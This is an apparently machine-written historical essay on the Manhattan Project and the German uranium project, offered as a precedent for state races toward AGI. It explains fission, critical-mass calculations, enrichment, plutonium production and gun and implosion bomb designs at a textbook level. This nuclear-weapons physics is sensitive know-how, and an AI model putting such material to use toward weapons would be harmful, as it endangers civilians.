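# The Manhattan Project and the German Atomic Programme as Precedents for a Race to a Dangerous Technology

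## Fission, the two kinds of atomic bomb and the wartime programmes

In the Manhattan Project, the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British help. Both countries took up the work largely because they feared that Nazi Germany would have a bomb first, although Germany had only a small research project and never began to build one. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite the episode as a precedent because they expect a similar fear of rivals to drive work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is an AI system at least as capable as people across almost all mental work, and superintelligence is one far more capable than people across the same range.

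In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the case deserves close study because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted the bomb in some form, and historians have documented the attempts well enough to compare where each got stuck. Ord treats the case as a source of hints and does not expect history to repeat itself exactly. Following the comparison requires some physics, most of which all five powers knew by 1940.

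### The chain reaction

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled to Sweden to escape Nazi persecution, and her nephew Otto Frisch soon worked out that the neutron was splitting the uranium nucleus into two large pieces, a process called fission. The physicist Cameron Reed (2020) explains in *Piles of piles* that the pieces together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and that the missing mass appears as energy, millions of times more per reaction than any chemical explosive yields. Each fission also releases two or three neutrons. If these split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the result is a chain reaction.

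Simple arithmetic shows how violent a chain reaction can be. A kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that matters for a bomb, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. If one stray neutron splits one nucleus and each fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles with every generation. After 80 doublings, a single generation comprises 2⁸⁰ fissions, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Adding the earlier generations gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is nearly the whole kilogram. *Time of Reaction*, a short explainer, calculates that a neutron moving at 10 million metres per second crosses a ball of uranium 10 centimetres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second, so 80 crossings take a little under a millionth of a second. The energy released equals that of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

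Because the reaction doubles with each generation, only about a thousandth of the energy has been released after 70 of the 80 doublings. Nearly all the rest comes in the last few generations, just when the heat is driving the metal apart. *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) describes a core in which an expansion of about one centimetre stops the reaction. The Hiroshima bomb split only about 2% of its uranium, roughly a kilogram, before it blew apart.

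A small lump of uranium does not explode at all, because too many neutrons escape through its surface before they hit a nucleus. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material in which a chain reaction sustains itself. Robert Serber, a physicist who lectured the first arrivals at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in April 1943, gave them a simple formula for the radius of a critical sphere:

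R = π √( λf λt / 3(ν − 1) )

Here λf is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission (17 centimetres in uranium-235), λt is the average distance before it scatters or causes a fission (3.5 centimetres), and ν is the number of neutrons per fission (2.6). The formula gives a radius of 11 centimetres and a mass of 106 kilograms. That is about twice the correct figure of 52 kilograms, because Serber simplified what happens at the surface. A tamper, a heavy shell that reflects escaping neutrons back into the core, can cut the required mass by half or more.

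Both distances in the formula shrink as the metal becomes denser, so the critical radius shrinks in proportion and the critical mass falls with the square of the density. Squeezing the metal to twice its normal density therefore reduces its critical mass to a quarter.

Natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. It is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, two isotopes, or atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. In February 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only the uranium-235, and the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* dates the experimental proof to early 1940. Fission releases fast neutrons, which travel at about 20 million metres per second. In natural uranium they mostly bounce off uranium-238 nuclei, losing speed, until one of those nuclei absorbs them, and the chain dies out.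 To keep the chain going, physicists found that they could either remove most of the uranium-238 or leave it in place and slow the neutrons down.

### Enriched uranium and the gun design

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7% by removing uranium-238. Isotopes of one element behave identically in chemical reactions, so every separation method has to exploit their difference in weight, which is about 1%. In gaseous diffusion, engineers push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Centrifuges spin the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards, and thermal diffusion relies on a temperature difference. The principles were familiar, but nobody had applied them to a heavy element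 on an industrial scale. Isotope separation eventually took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

Once there was enough enriched uranium, building a bomb from it was comparatively easy. The designers made two pieces, each too small to explode by itself, and placed them at opposite ends of something like an artillery barrel. A conventional explosive fired one piece into the other, and together they exceeded the critical mass. At the highest speed a gun could reach, about 1,000 metres per second, the pieces took about 100 millionths of a second to join fully. A stray neutron in that interval could start the chain reaction too early and lose most of the explosive energy, but uranium-235 emits so few neutrons of its own that the risk was acceptable.

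This route did depend on recognising that a bomb has to run on fast neutrons, which was easy to miss. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so they were the natural first thought, but in the time they take to slow down, the uranium heats up and scatters before much of it has split. According to Ord, the American programme overlooked the fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British, who had the idea from a memorandum by Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, pointed it out.

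### Piles, plutonium and implosion

Slowing the neutrons is useless for a bomb, but it makes fission more likely than capture in natural uranium. When a neutron moves at only a couple of thousand metres per second, a uranium-238 nucleus is more likely to scatter it than to capture it, and a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times as likely to fission as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture the neutron. Natural uranium contains about 142 nuclei of uranium-238 for each one of uranium-235, so the odds still favour fission by about 1.4 to 1. Reed says that slowing the neutrons has the same effect as enriching the uranium.

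The material that slows the neutrons, called a moderator, must not absorb too many of them, as ordinary water does. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, works well, and so does very pure graphite. The uranium sits in separate lumps throughout the moderator so that neutrons slow down between lumps. People in the 1940s called this arrangement, now known as a reactor, a pile. They also used the word for experimental assemblies too small to sustain a reaction.

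A pile cannot become a bomb. Operators control it by sliding rods of neutron-absorbing material in and out. If the rods failed, the pile would melt rather than explode like a bomb, because its reaction is far too slow. The neutrons that drive it move about ten thousand times more slowly than those in a bomb, so 80 generations would take roughly a hundredth of a second or longer, instead of a millionth. A wartime government might want a pile to power submarines, since it needs no oxygen, so a country building piles was not necessarily building a bomb.

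A pile is important for weapons because it produces plutonium as a by-product. Some of the uranium-238 in it captures neutrons and becomes uranium-239, which decays first into neptunium and then into plutonium, a new element that splits about as easily as uranium-235. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley isolated plutonium in early 1941. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract it, which makes enrichment unnecessary. The used fuel is so radioactive that the Americans ran their separation plant by remote control, watching through an early form of closed-circuit television.

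The Los Alamos designers at first intended to fire plutonium from a gun as well, but plutonium-240 made this unworkable. This isotope forms when plutonium-239 in a pile captures a neutron, and its nuclei split spontaneously, nearly half a million times per second in each kilogram. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6 kilograms of plutonium. If just 1% of that were plutonium-240, by Reed's calculation, the core would emit over 70,000 neutrons a second, or about seven during the 100 millionths of a second that a gun needs. Any one of them could set off the reaction too early, and the pieces would melt before they met. Measurements on pile-made plutonium confirmed the problem in the summer of 1944, and the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July, according to the US Department of Energy.

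The only solution was to assemble the critical mass faster. In an implosion bomb, explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium drive shock waves inwards and compress it until a mass that was below critical becomes critical at its new density. The compression has to finish within a few millionths of a second, which leaves stray neutrons much less time to start the chain reaction too early. It also has to be almost perfectly symmetrical, and in mid-1944 few people could be confident of achieving that. Uranium-235 was extremely hard to obtain but easy to detonate, while plutonium was cheaper to obtain but very hard to detonate. Ord suspects that the Americans might have dropped plutonium had they understood the plutonium-240 problem at the start.

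### Which steps were necessary and which had substitutes

Ord diagrams the prerequisites of an atomic bomb programme. At the highest level, a country had to understand the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), make a major political commitment, and develop a bomb. It could develop the bomb by either of two routes, each with its own requirements.

| | Uranium-235 bomb | Plutonium bomb |
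|---|---|---|
| Idea | A fast-neutron reaction in nearly pure uranium-235 | A bomb made of plutonium bred in a pile |
| Necessary steps to the material | Natural uranium; isotope separation | Natural uranium; an efficient pile layout; a suitable moderator; a working pile; chemical separation |
| Alternatives within those steps | Centrifuge, electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion or thermal diffusion | Graphite or heavy water |
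| Way of detonating it | Gun | Implosion |

Read this way, the diagram contains six complete routes, four through enrichment and two through a pile. Thermal diffusion is included only for completeness, since it could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade. The centrifuge route existed only in principle during the war. British, American and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges, but small groups made them work soon afterwards, using existing engineering techniques and achieving about 50 times the efficiency of the other methods.

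A single mistake could rule out one of the several alternatives for years. British and German physicists both mismeasured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Americans later corrected the British, but nobody corrected the Germans, who had to depend on scarce heavy water. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly but wrongly ruled out a pile of natural uranium, because they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which cannot sustain a reaction without enrichment.

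Ord also grades each box from easy to extreme, but the evidence for these grades is weaker than for the diagram's logic. Only the American programme, with its British partners, finished during the war, so the grades for the later steps rest on one success and on Ord's judgement of why others stopped short. The diagram also omits the order of events and lesser connections, such as the usefulness of piles for learning how uranium behaves. Its logic can still help outsiders judge a rival's progress. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were working on it, as the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* records. This was a reasonable cause for alarm, but natural uranium is one box among many, and a relatively easy one for most of the powers, so having it was weak evidence that a country was close to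 a bomb or even trying to make one.

### Five programmes of very different size

Nobody gained much of a head start from the basic concepts. In the spring of 1939 a French team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and physicists in several countries had already seen the possibility. The difference between the five powers was how much they then committed.

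The American bomb programme employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand of the country's inhabitants. Britain led in theoretical work until 1941 but, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), could not spare the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival. It accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site, including, by Los Alamos National Laboratory's count, 19 to Los Alamos.

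Germany's effort remained at research scale, and none of its piles sustained a chain reaction. Reed counts some 90 piles in six countries up to the end of 1946, about 60 of them American and 20 German. This generous count includes test columns without uranium and treats rebuilt piles as new. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939, neglected it after the German invasion of 1941, and restarted it in February 1943 with about twenty physicists and a small staff, according to the American Nuclear Museum.

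Japan had two projects, because its army and navy would not work together for most of the war. The army authorised bomb research in April 1941 under Yoshio Nishina, a physicist who had studied with Bohr and had built the first cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) outside the United States. The project, Ni-Go, grew to about 100 researchers and tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion until Allied bombing destroyed the apparatus in the spring of 1945. The navy's project, F-Go, worked on centrifuges in Kyoto and began with less than $80,000. Search parties looked for uranium as far away as Mongolia and Burma but found no useful ore. The Nuclear Museum's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) attributes the failure mainly to low priority and lack of uranium. It dismisses a persistent story that Japan tested a bomb in Korea, which comes from a newspaper article with one pseudonymous source.

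A Japanese navy committee that met from July 1942 to March 1943 concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war and that Japan would need ten years. It then disbanded, having badly underestimated the speed of the American project. Although its members suspected that a rival was at work, they saw no reason to hurry, whereas in Britain and the United States the mere possibility of a German bomb was enough to start a programme. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, adds that Japan had no lobby of frightened scientists pressing the government to act, as Britain and the United States did.

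### Chronology, 1938 to 1949

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin | American Institute of Physics |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs a letter to Roosevelt, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilárd, on the possibility of uranium bombs | American Institute of Physics |
| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland; German Army Ordnance takes over uranium research | Reed |
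| March 1940 | The Frisch-Peierls memorandum reaches the British government's scientific advisers | American Institute of Physics |
| July to October 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible; Roosevelt learns of the British results and authorises planning | American Institute of Physics |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and the United States enters the war; the German army decides to cut its uranium funding | Reed |
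| 13 August 1942 | The US Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District | Department of Energy |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction | Department of Energy |
| 1944 | Alsos, the American mission investigating German atomic work, dispels Allied fears of a German bomb | Department of Energy |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders | Department of Energy |
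| 16 July to 9 August 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, then bombs Hiroshima (6 August) and Nagasaki (9 August) | Department of Energy |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | Department of Energy |

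## How fear of a German bomb started the British and American programmes

In a race, at least two parties pursue the same prize, which is worth more to whoever gets it first, and each party adjusts its effort to what it believes about the other. Gosling (1999) writes in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that a race for the bomb was on by the spring of 1942. Britain and the United States behaved as if it was, but whether Germany was also racing is a separate question.

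The advantage of coming first can be large or small. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that could each build superintelligence, and rates the winner's advantage from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). When the advantage is near 0, a state loses little by letting a rival go ahead and catching up later.

The condition about effort concerns beliefs, which can be wrong. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, points out that a state unaware of a technology's military value has no motive to race for it. By the same reasoning, a state that wrongly believes a rival is close behind has as strong a motive to race as one that is right. The result is a one-sided race, in which one state spends money and hurries to beat a rival that is not pursuing the technology. To that state it feels the same as a real race, and the state can tell the difference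 only if it has information about its rival.

An arms race is a competition in stockpiles. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rival nations at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year and arms-race growth above 10%. Britain and Germany before 1914 are a standard example. Each could count the other's battleships, and the contest had no set end point. In 1940 there were no atomic bombs to count, so judging a rival's progress meant guessing what was happening in a few laboratories.

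### The evidence for German interest

The first cause for alarm was Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission in Berlin. In the summer of 1939 Szilárd and two other Hungarian refugee physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, decided that somebody had to warn the American government, and Szilárd took the matter to Einstein. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*, says Einstein knew little of the nuclear physics but was deeply involved in writing and revising the warning letter.

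Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was more cautious than its reputation suggests. In *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) called a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but a bomb only "conceivable". He thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft but could be carried into a port by boat. He did not ask Roosevelt for a programme to build a bomb. He asked for a trusted go-between with the physicists, help in securing uranium ore, and money for experiments that university budgets could not cover.

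Einstein mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph of his letter to Roosevelt. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and Einstein suggested that this "might perhaps be understood" because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American uranium experiments. The inference from an export ban to a government project therefore rested on von Weizsäcker's family connection.

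Better evidence came in March 1940, when Einstein wrote again to report that German uranium research had become secret and had spread to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics. The government (in fact the army) had taken over the institute and sent its director on leave, apparently for the rest of the war. The takeover suggested that Germany saw military value in the research. By 1941 the British also knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water.

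All of this was good evidence that Germans were working on uranium, but it did not show whether they were working towards a bomb or a pile. The heavy water suggested a pile. According to the Nuclear Museum, some of those alarmed by the reports still concluded that Germany had a two-year start and could have a usable weapon by 1942 or 1943.

### The argument for a counter-threat

The British programme grew from the memorandum that Frisch and Peierls, both refugee physicists in Britain, wrote in March 1940. One part is technical and the other is in plain language. In the plain part, Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, say that they do not feel competent to discuss the strategic value of a bomb, and then set out a strategic argument that shaped the next five years. Its steps are these:

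1. About a pound of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and a country could separate that much in a matter of months.
2. Germany may already be making one.
3. No shelter could protect a population against it.
4. The most effective reply would be the threat of a similar bomb.
5. A country that waits for news of a German bomb will start too late.

They concluded that Britain should begin production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the result.

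The claim that shelters would not work followed fairly directly from the expected blast and radiation. Most of the rest was guesswork, and Frisch and Peierls admitted much of this. They wrote that their estimate of the critical size rested on unconfirmed theoretical ideas, and proposed separating a small sample of uranium-235 to test them. They had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost, though they called it "certainly not prohibitive". Their preferred separation method, thermal diffusion, later proved unable to enrich uranium to weapons grade.

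Frisch and Peierls had no information about Germany. They reasoned that German physicists could have had the same idea, since the necessary data were public. They allowed that quite possibly nobody in Germany had, and urged secrecy so that no rumour would prompt the idea there. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941), which the British government had set up to examine the proposal, went further and wrote that its approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist". But the same report observes that the Americans, who had plenty of capable physicists, were putting most of their effort into producing energy and not into a bomb.

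The counter-threat assumed that fear of retaliation would restrain Hitler. It also assumed that Britain would be willing to retaliate with a weapon that Frisch and Peierls thought might be unsuitable for British use because it would kill so many civilians. If both assumptions held, the danger was a long German monopoly. Britain did not strictly have to build the bomb first, because a British bomb that came shortly after a German one would still deter Hitler.

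The argument that waiting would be fatal depended on how long separation took and whether anyone could detect it. Physicists underestimated the difficulty of separation, which weakened the argument in one respect and strengthened it in another. If a bomb takes years instead of months, a late starter is in a worse position, so the case for starting early is stronger. But Frisch and Peierls also expected a separation plant to be small enough to escape notice, whereas the real American plants were enormous. Had physicists known in 1940 what separation would require, they could have expected a German effort to be less likely and much easier to spot. Because they thought a plant could be small, the lack of any sign of one could not reassure them.

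### Estimates that were wrong in a useful direction

The cost of a uranium bomb depends on the mass of uranium-235 it needs multiplied by the work of separating each kilogram. In 1939 nobody knew either figure, and early opinion was discouraging. Ord quotes Bohr as saying it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory".

| Date | Estimate | Uranium needed | Cost of separation plant | Time to a bomb |
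|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin in Paris, as reported by Ord | 44 tons, or 13 with a neutron reflector | None given | None given |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 600 grams critical mass; about 1 kg for a bomb | "Not prohibitive" | Several months for separation, at best |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 25 lb, roughly 10 kg | £5 million ($20 million) | End of 1943 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg | $50 million to $100 million | Three or four years |
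| August 1945 | Hiroshima bomb, from figures in Ord | 64 kg, enriched to 80% | At least $870 million | Used on 6 August 1945 |

Ord describes Perrin's estimate of 44 tons as a figure for uranium-235, which is probably a mistake. Frisch and Peierls wrote ten months later that nobody seemed to have seriously considered using nearly pure uranium-235, so Perrin was more likely calculating for natural uranium. The estimate therefore fell from tons to "a pound or two", as Frisch later put it, mostly because he and Peierls calculated for nearly pure uranium-235 instead.

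It came partly from an error as well. No one had measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission, and they assumed a fission cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. (A cross-section is the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron.) The true value is about an eighth of that. With their figure a neutron travels only 2.6 centimetres before causing a fission, when the real distance is about 17. They calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and took the density of the metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre:

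mass = (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams

The correct critical mass, 52 kilograms, corresponds to a radius of nearly 9 centimetres. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a radius about four times too small made the estimated mass almost 90 times too small. The error would have been larger if the estimate had included scattering, which keeps neutrons inside the metal longer and so reduces the amount needed.

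The low figure made a bomb look quicker to produce and easier to deliver. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a plant with 100,000 diffusion tubes would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, it would produce enough for their one-kilogram bomb in ten days, whereas 52 kilograms would have taken 17 months. Einstein had written that a bomb might have to be carried by ship, but a bomber could easily lift the one Frisch and Peierls described.

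By July 1941 the MAUD Committee had a better figure for the mass, but its cost estimates were still far too low. Ord calculates that the American separation plants cost more than 40 times what the committee had estimated for a British plant. Ord assumes that the British plant would have produced ten bombs a year, but the committee's report specifies a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, or three bombs a month. The gap is therefore even wider if the plants are compared by the number of bombs. Comparing them by kilograms is fair, because at the end of the war the American plants produced roughly 25 kilograms a month, enough for one bomb every two months, and the British had planned for 30. Running costs per bomb were about $97 million instead of the estimated $1.4 million. The committee also underestimated the force of the explosion. It predicted the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT, while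 Ord puts the energy of the Hiroshima bomb at about 13,000 tons.

A government deciding whether to build a bomb as insurance against a German one has to compare the cost with the harm avoided, multiplied by the chance that the German bomb exists. If it underestimates the cost by a factor of 40, a chance 40 times smaller is enough to justify starting. At an estimated £5 million, Britain could justify starting without thinking a German bomb likely. The MAUD Committee called even this sum a "very large expenditure", and it is hard to imagine it recommending a plant at more than £200 million in the middle of the war. The committee was nonetheless right in its main conclusion, that a bomb was practicable.

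The purpose of the bomb had also begun to shift. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a deterrent, but the MAUD Committee recommended the work because it expected "decisive results in the war". The committee also gave a reason that did not depend on Germany, which was that the effort would not be wasted if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

### Why the United States waited until 1941

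Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, took Einstein's letter of warning to the White House on 11 October 1939, and by breakfast the next day the president had agreed to act. In Gosling's account, Roosevelt believed that the country could not risk letting Hitler alone possess atomic bombs. He then appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and in February 1940 the government made its first payment, of $6,000.

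Much of the hesitation was technical. Fermi, who was building piles at Columbia University, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Gosling says that physicists understood by 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons, but they could not test whether the reaction would work because they had no enriched uranium. Research money went mainly to isotope separation and piles, which might one day power ships.

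In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution and chief organiser of American war research, took over the Briggs committee and barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons. This did not help the American programme, because it excluded Szilárd, Wigner and Teller, who were among those most worried about Germany.

Early in 1941 Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, began to press for faster work. Karl Compton, a physicist then working on radar, passed the complaint to Bush and warned that Germany was undoubtedly making progress and that Briggs was too slow. Bush ordered a review from the National Academy of Sciences, under Compton's brother Arthur. Arthur Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* records the review's judgement that the chance of a slow chain reaction in natural uranium was better than even, perhaps within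 18 months. Fermi's pile in Chicago kept roughly to that schedule. But the first report, of 17 May, could give no date for a bomb except that it would not come before 1945, and discussed it only in terms of slow neutrons. A second report in July promised no immediate applications, so Bush still had nothing to build despite the explicit warning about Germany.

In the best-known version of the story, Briggs received the MAUD report and locked it away. After weeks without a reply, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to Washington and found that Briggs had not shown the report to the committee. The Nuclear Museum quotes Oliphant as calling Briggs "this inarticulate and unimpressive man". Oliphant then went to Lawrence, through whom the message reached Bush. Szilárd later said that Congress ought to create a medal for meddling foreigners and give Oliphant the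 first one.

Briggs did keep the report from the working scientists, but Gosling records that Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy in this work, had received a draft in July through their London office. Oliphant's visit probably mattered most because it won over physicists such as Lawrence, whose support Bush needed for another review. In September Conant was telling colleagues that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got", according to the Nuclear Museum.

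On 9 October 1941 Bush presented the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible on research and development but to seek further permission before any production. Bush had not waited for the third academy report, which arrived on 6 November. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) gave a wide range for the critical mass because nobody had yet measured the fast-neutron cross-section directly. It expected bombs in three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The Hiroshima bomb fell three years and nine months later. The academy's cost estimate of up to $100 million for separation and about $30 million for the rest was too low by a factor of at least ten.

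According to calculations in the same report, one to ten tons of uranium-235 would be enough to devastate Germany's military and industrial targets. This plan for winning a war went well beyond a deterrent. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* recounts that Conant announced an "all out" effort to the uranium committee on 6 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. Roosevelt did not approve the November report in writing until 19 January 1942, in a note advising Bush to keep it "in your own safe". The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* reproduces the note.

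The evidence about Germany changed little between the $6,000 in funding and the all-out effort. In the meantime, American officials had learned from scientists they trusted how a bomb would work, that an aircraft could carry it, roughly what it would cost, and when it could be ready. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the American investment without the German uranium project and credible reports of it. That seems right, but the two idle years suggest that the fear of a German bomb was necessary but not sufficient.

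### Whether the fear was reasonable

Frisch later explained that the two physicists had not dropped the idea because the country was at war and some German scientists had very probably thought of the same thing. Ord largely agrees. Germany had shown political interest earlier than the United States, and it had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. Even with hindsight, Ord considers the threat serious and regards racing as a reasonable way to keep Hitler from having the only atomic weapons. But Ord also notes that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German research, a harm the scientists could have predicted.

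This defence works well for the belief that Germany might be building a bomb, which is all an insurance policy requires. It works less well for the belief that Germany was ahead, which did more to create the urgency but which the evidence of 1941 did not support. That belief needed checking, and the British and American governments made very little effort to check it. Ord finds it surprising that governments so worried about a German bomb did almost no spying on the German programme until late in the war, although they went to great lengths to sabotage its heavy water.

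To find out whether Germany was working on a bomb, Frisch and Peierls had suggested collecting data on the Czechoslovak uranium mines, watching for German purchases of uranium abroad, and locating Klaus Clusius. Clusius, a chemist in Munich, had invented the separation method they favoured, and they expected him to be in charge of any German plant.

These checks were not equally useful. News that Germany was mining or buying uranium would have caused alarm without showing whether it was building a bomb. The same was true of heavy water, which the MAUD Committee thought unlikely to be of immediate value in the war, though that judgement did not take plutonium into account. Clusius's activities were a better clue, because only isotope separation pointed clearly to a uranium bomb. But finding nothing would not have reassured anyone who still believed that a separation plant could be small and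 hidden. By late 1941, when American reviewers expected separation to cost $50 million or more, a search for large construction sites and heavy electricity use would have been more informative than it had seemed in 1940.

Human sources were no easier to interpret. *S 1 Executive Committee*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes a message from Germany which reported that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German work, was delaying it as much as possible. It also advised the Americans to hurry. Readers could take the message as evidence that the German programme was slow or that it was an urgent threat, and those who were already afraid would probably pay more attention to the advice to hurry.

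Einstein came to regret the letter. Ord quotes him as saying in 1947 that, if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing". According to the website Madan, the chemist Linus Pauling noted in a diary in 1954 that Einstein had called signing the letter the "one great mistake in my life", though Einstein also cited the danger of a German bomb as some justification. Einstein probably exaggerated the letter's effect. The letter produced the Briggs committee, but the decision of October 1941 owed far more to the British calculations.

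The regret is right, though, about which information was missing. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races, also concludes that knowing whether a rival is racing is very valuable. That knowledge would have been most useful between October 1941 and the summer of 1942, when Roosevelt had approved research but not production and most of the money was unspent.

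## What the German uranium project did, 1939 to 1945

In those same months the German army was withdrawing from uranium research. Historians call the country's wartime work on fission the German uranium project. Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, ran it until 1942, when the Reich Research Council, a civilian body that funded science, took over. The project came under military direction three years before the American one did but never employed more than about a hundred people.

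### Two starts in April 1939

In April 1939 scientists in two German cities alerted two different branches of the government. After the physicist Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on fission at Göttingen, a senior colleague, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The letter reached Abraham Esau, head of physics at the Reich Research Council, who called a meeting in Berlin. Reed dates the meeting to 29 April, while *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) dates it to 24 April. The participants recommended securing the country's uranium and banning its export. This was probably the halt in sales that Einstein reported to Roosevelt that August. If so, the American alarm began with the actions of a civilian group that the German army soon pushed aside.

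In the other letter, dated 24 April, the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg told the War Office that fission could lead to very powerful explosives. After the war Harteck explained that scientific research had no support in those days. Erich Schumann, the head of research at Army Ordnance, passed the matter to Kurt Diebner, an army physicist who knew nuclear physics and explosives. In June Army Ordnance created a nuclear section for Diebner, which Popp and de Klerk describe as the first military office for nuclear power in the world.

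Around the outbreak of war, Army Ordnance ordered Esau to stop, took the uranium oxide he had collected, and drafted the Göttingen physicists. On 16 September 1939 Diebner gathered some of Germany's leading experimenters, among them Otto Hahn, but did not invite Esau. Many of them doubted that a chain reaction was possible, because uranium-235 is so scarce. Erich Bagge, a young physicist from Leipzig, suggested bringing in his former teacher, Werner Heisenberg, to work out the theory. At a second meeting ten days later, Heisenberg described two uses of fission, a pile with a suitable moderator and an explosive made of separated uranium-235. Diebner and Bagge then divided up the work. Heisenberg took the theory, Bagge the behaviour of neutrons in heavy water, and Harteck the separation of isotopes.

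The army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Physics in Berlin, a takeover that Einstein reported in his second letter. Its Dutch director, Peter Debye, left for the United States rather than become a German citizen. Schumann put Diebner in charge, although the institute's staff thought him a mediocre scientist and wanted Heisenberg. Heisenberg became an adviser and travelled from Leipzig every week.

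### Heisenberg's theory and the rival groups

Heisenberg set out the theory of the pile in two secret reports, in December 1939 and February 1940. According to Walker's *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005), which draws partly on institute papers that Soviet forces took in 1945, all later German work was based on these reports. Heisenberg correctly identified heavy water and very pure carbon as suitable moderators for natural uranium. He adopted Harteck's idea of keeping the uranium and the moderator in separate regions, and he calculated that a pile would need about five tons of heavy water. He wrote that an explosive would require nearly pure uranium-235.

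Heisenberg wrongly expected a pile to regulate itself. He thought hotter uranium would capture more neutrons without splitting, so the temperature would settle at about 800°C. Hot uranium does capture somewhat more neutrons, but Reed points out that neutrons slow down mostly in the moderator, outside the uranium, where this effect is very small. A pile can therefore run out of control. Nobody in the project caught the error during the war, and none of the German piles had control rods.

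Twenty-two institutes in 12 cities worked on the project. Heisenberg supervised piles in two of the cities. In Leipzig the physicist Robert Döpel built spherical ones with the help of his wife Klara, who was a lawyer, and one technician. In Berlin Karl Wirtz built cylindrical ones in a hut called the Virus House, a name chosen to keep the curious away. Diebner had a separate army laboratory at Gottow, south of Berlin. Early in 1940 Army Ordnance ordered the groups to keep their results secret even from one another, and from then on it decided which reports to circulate.

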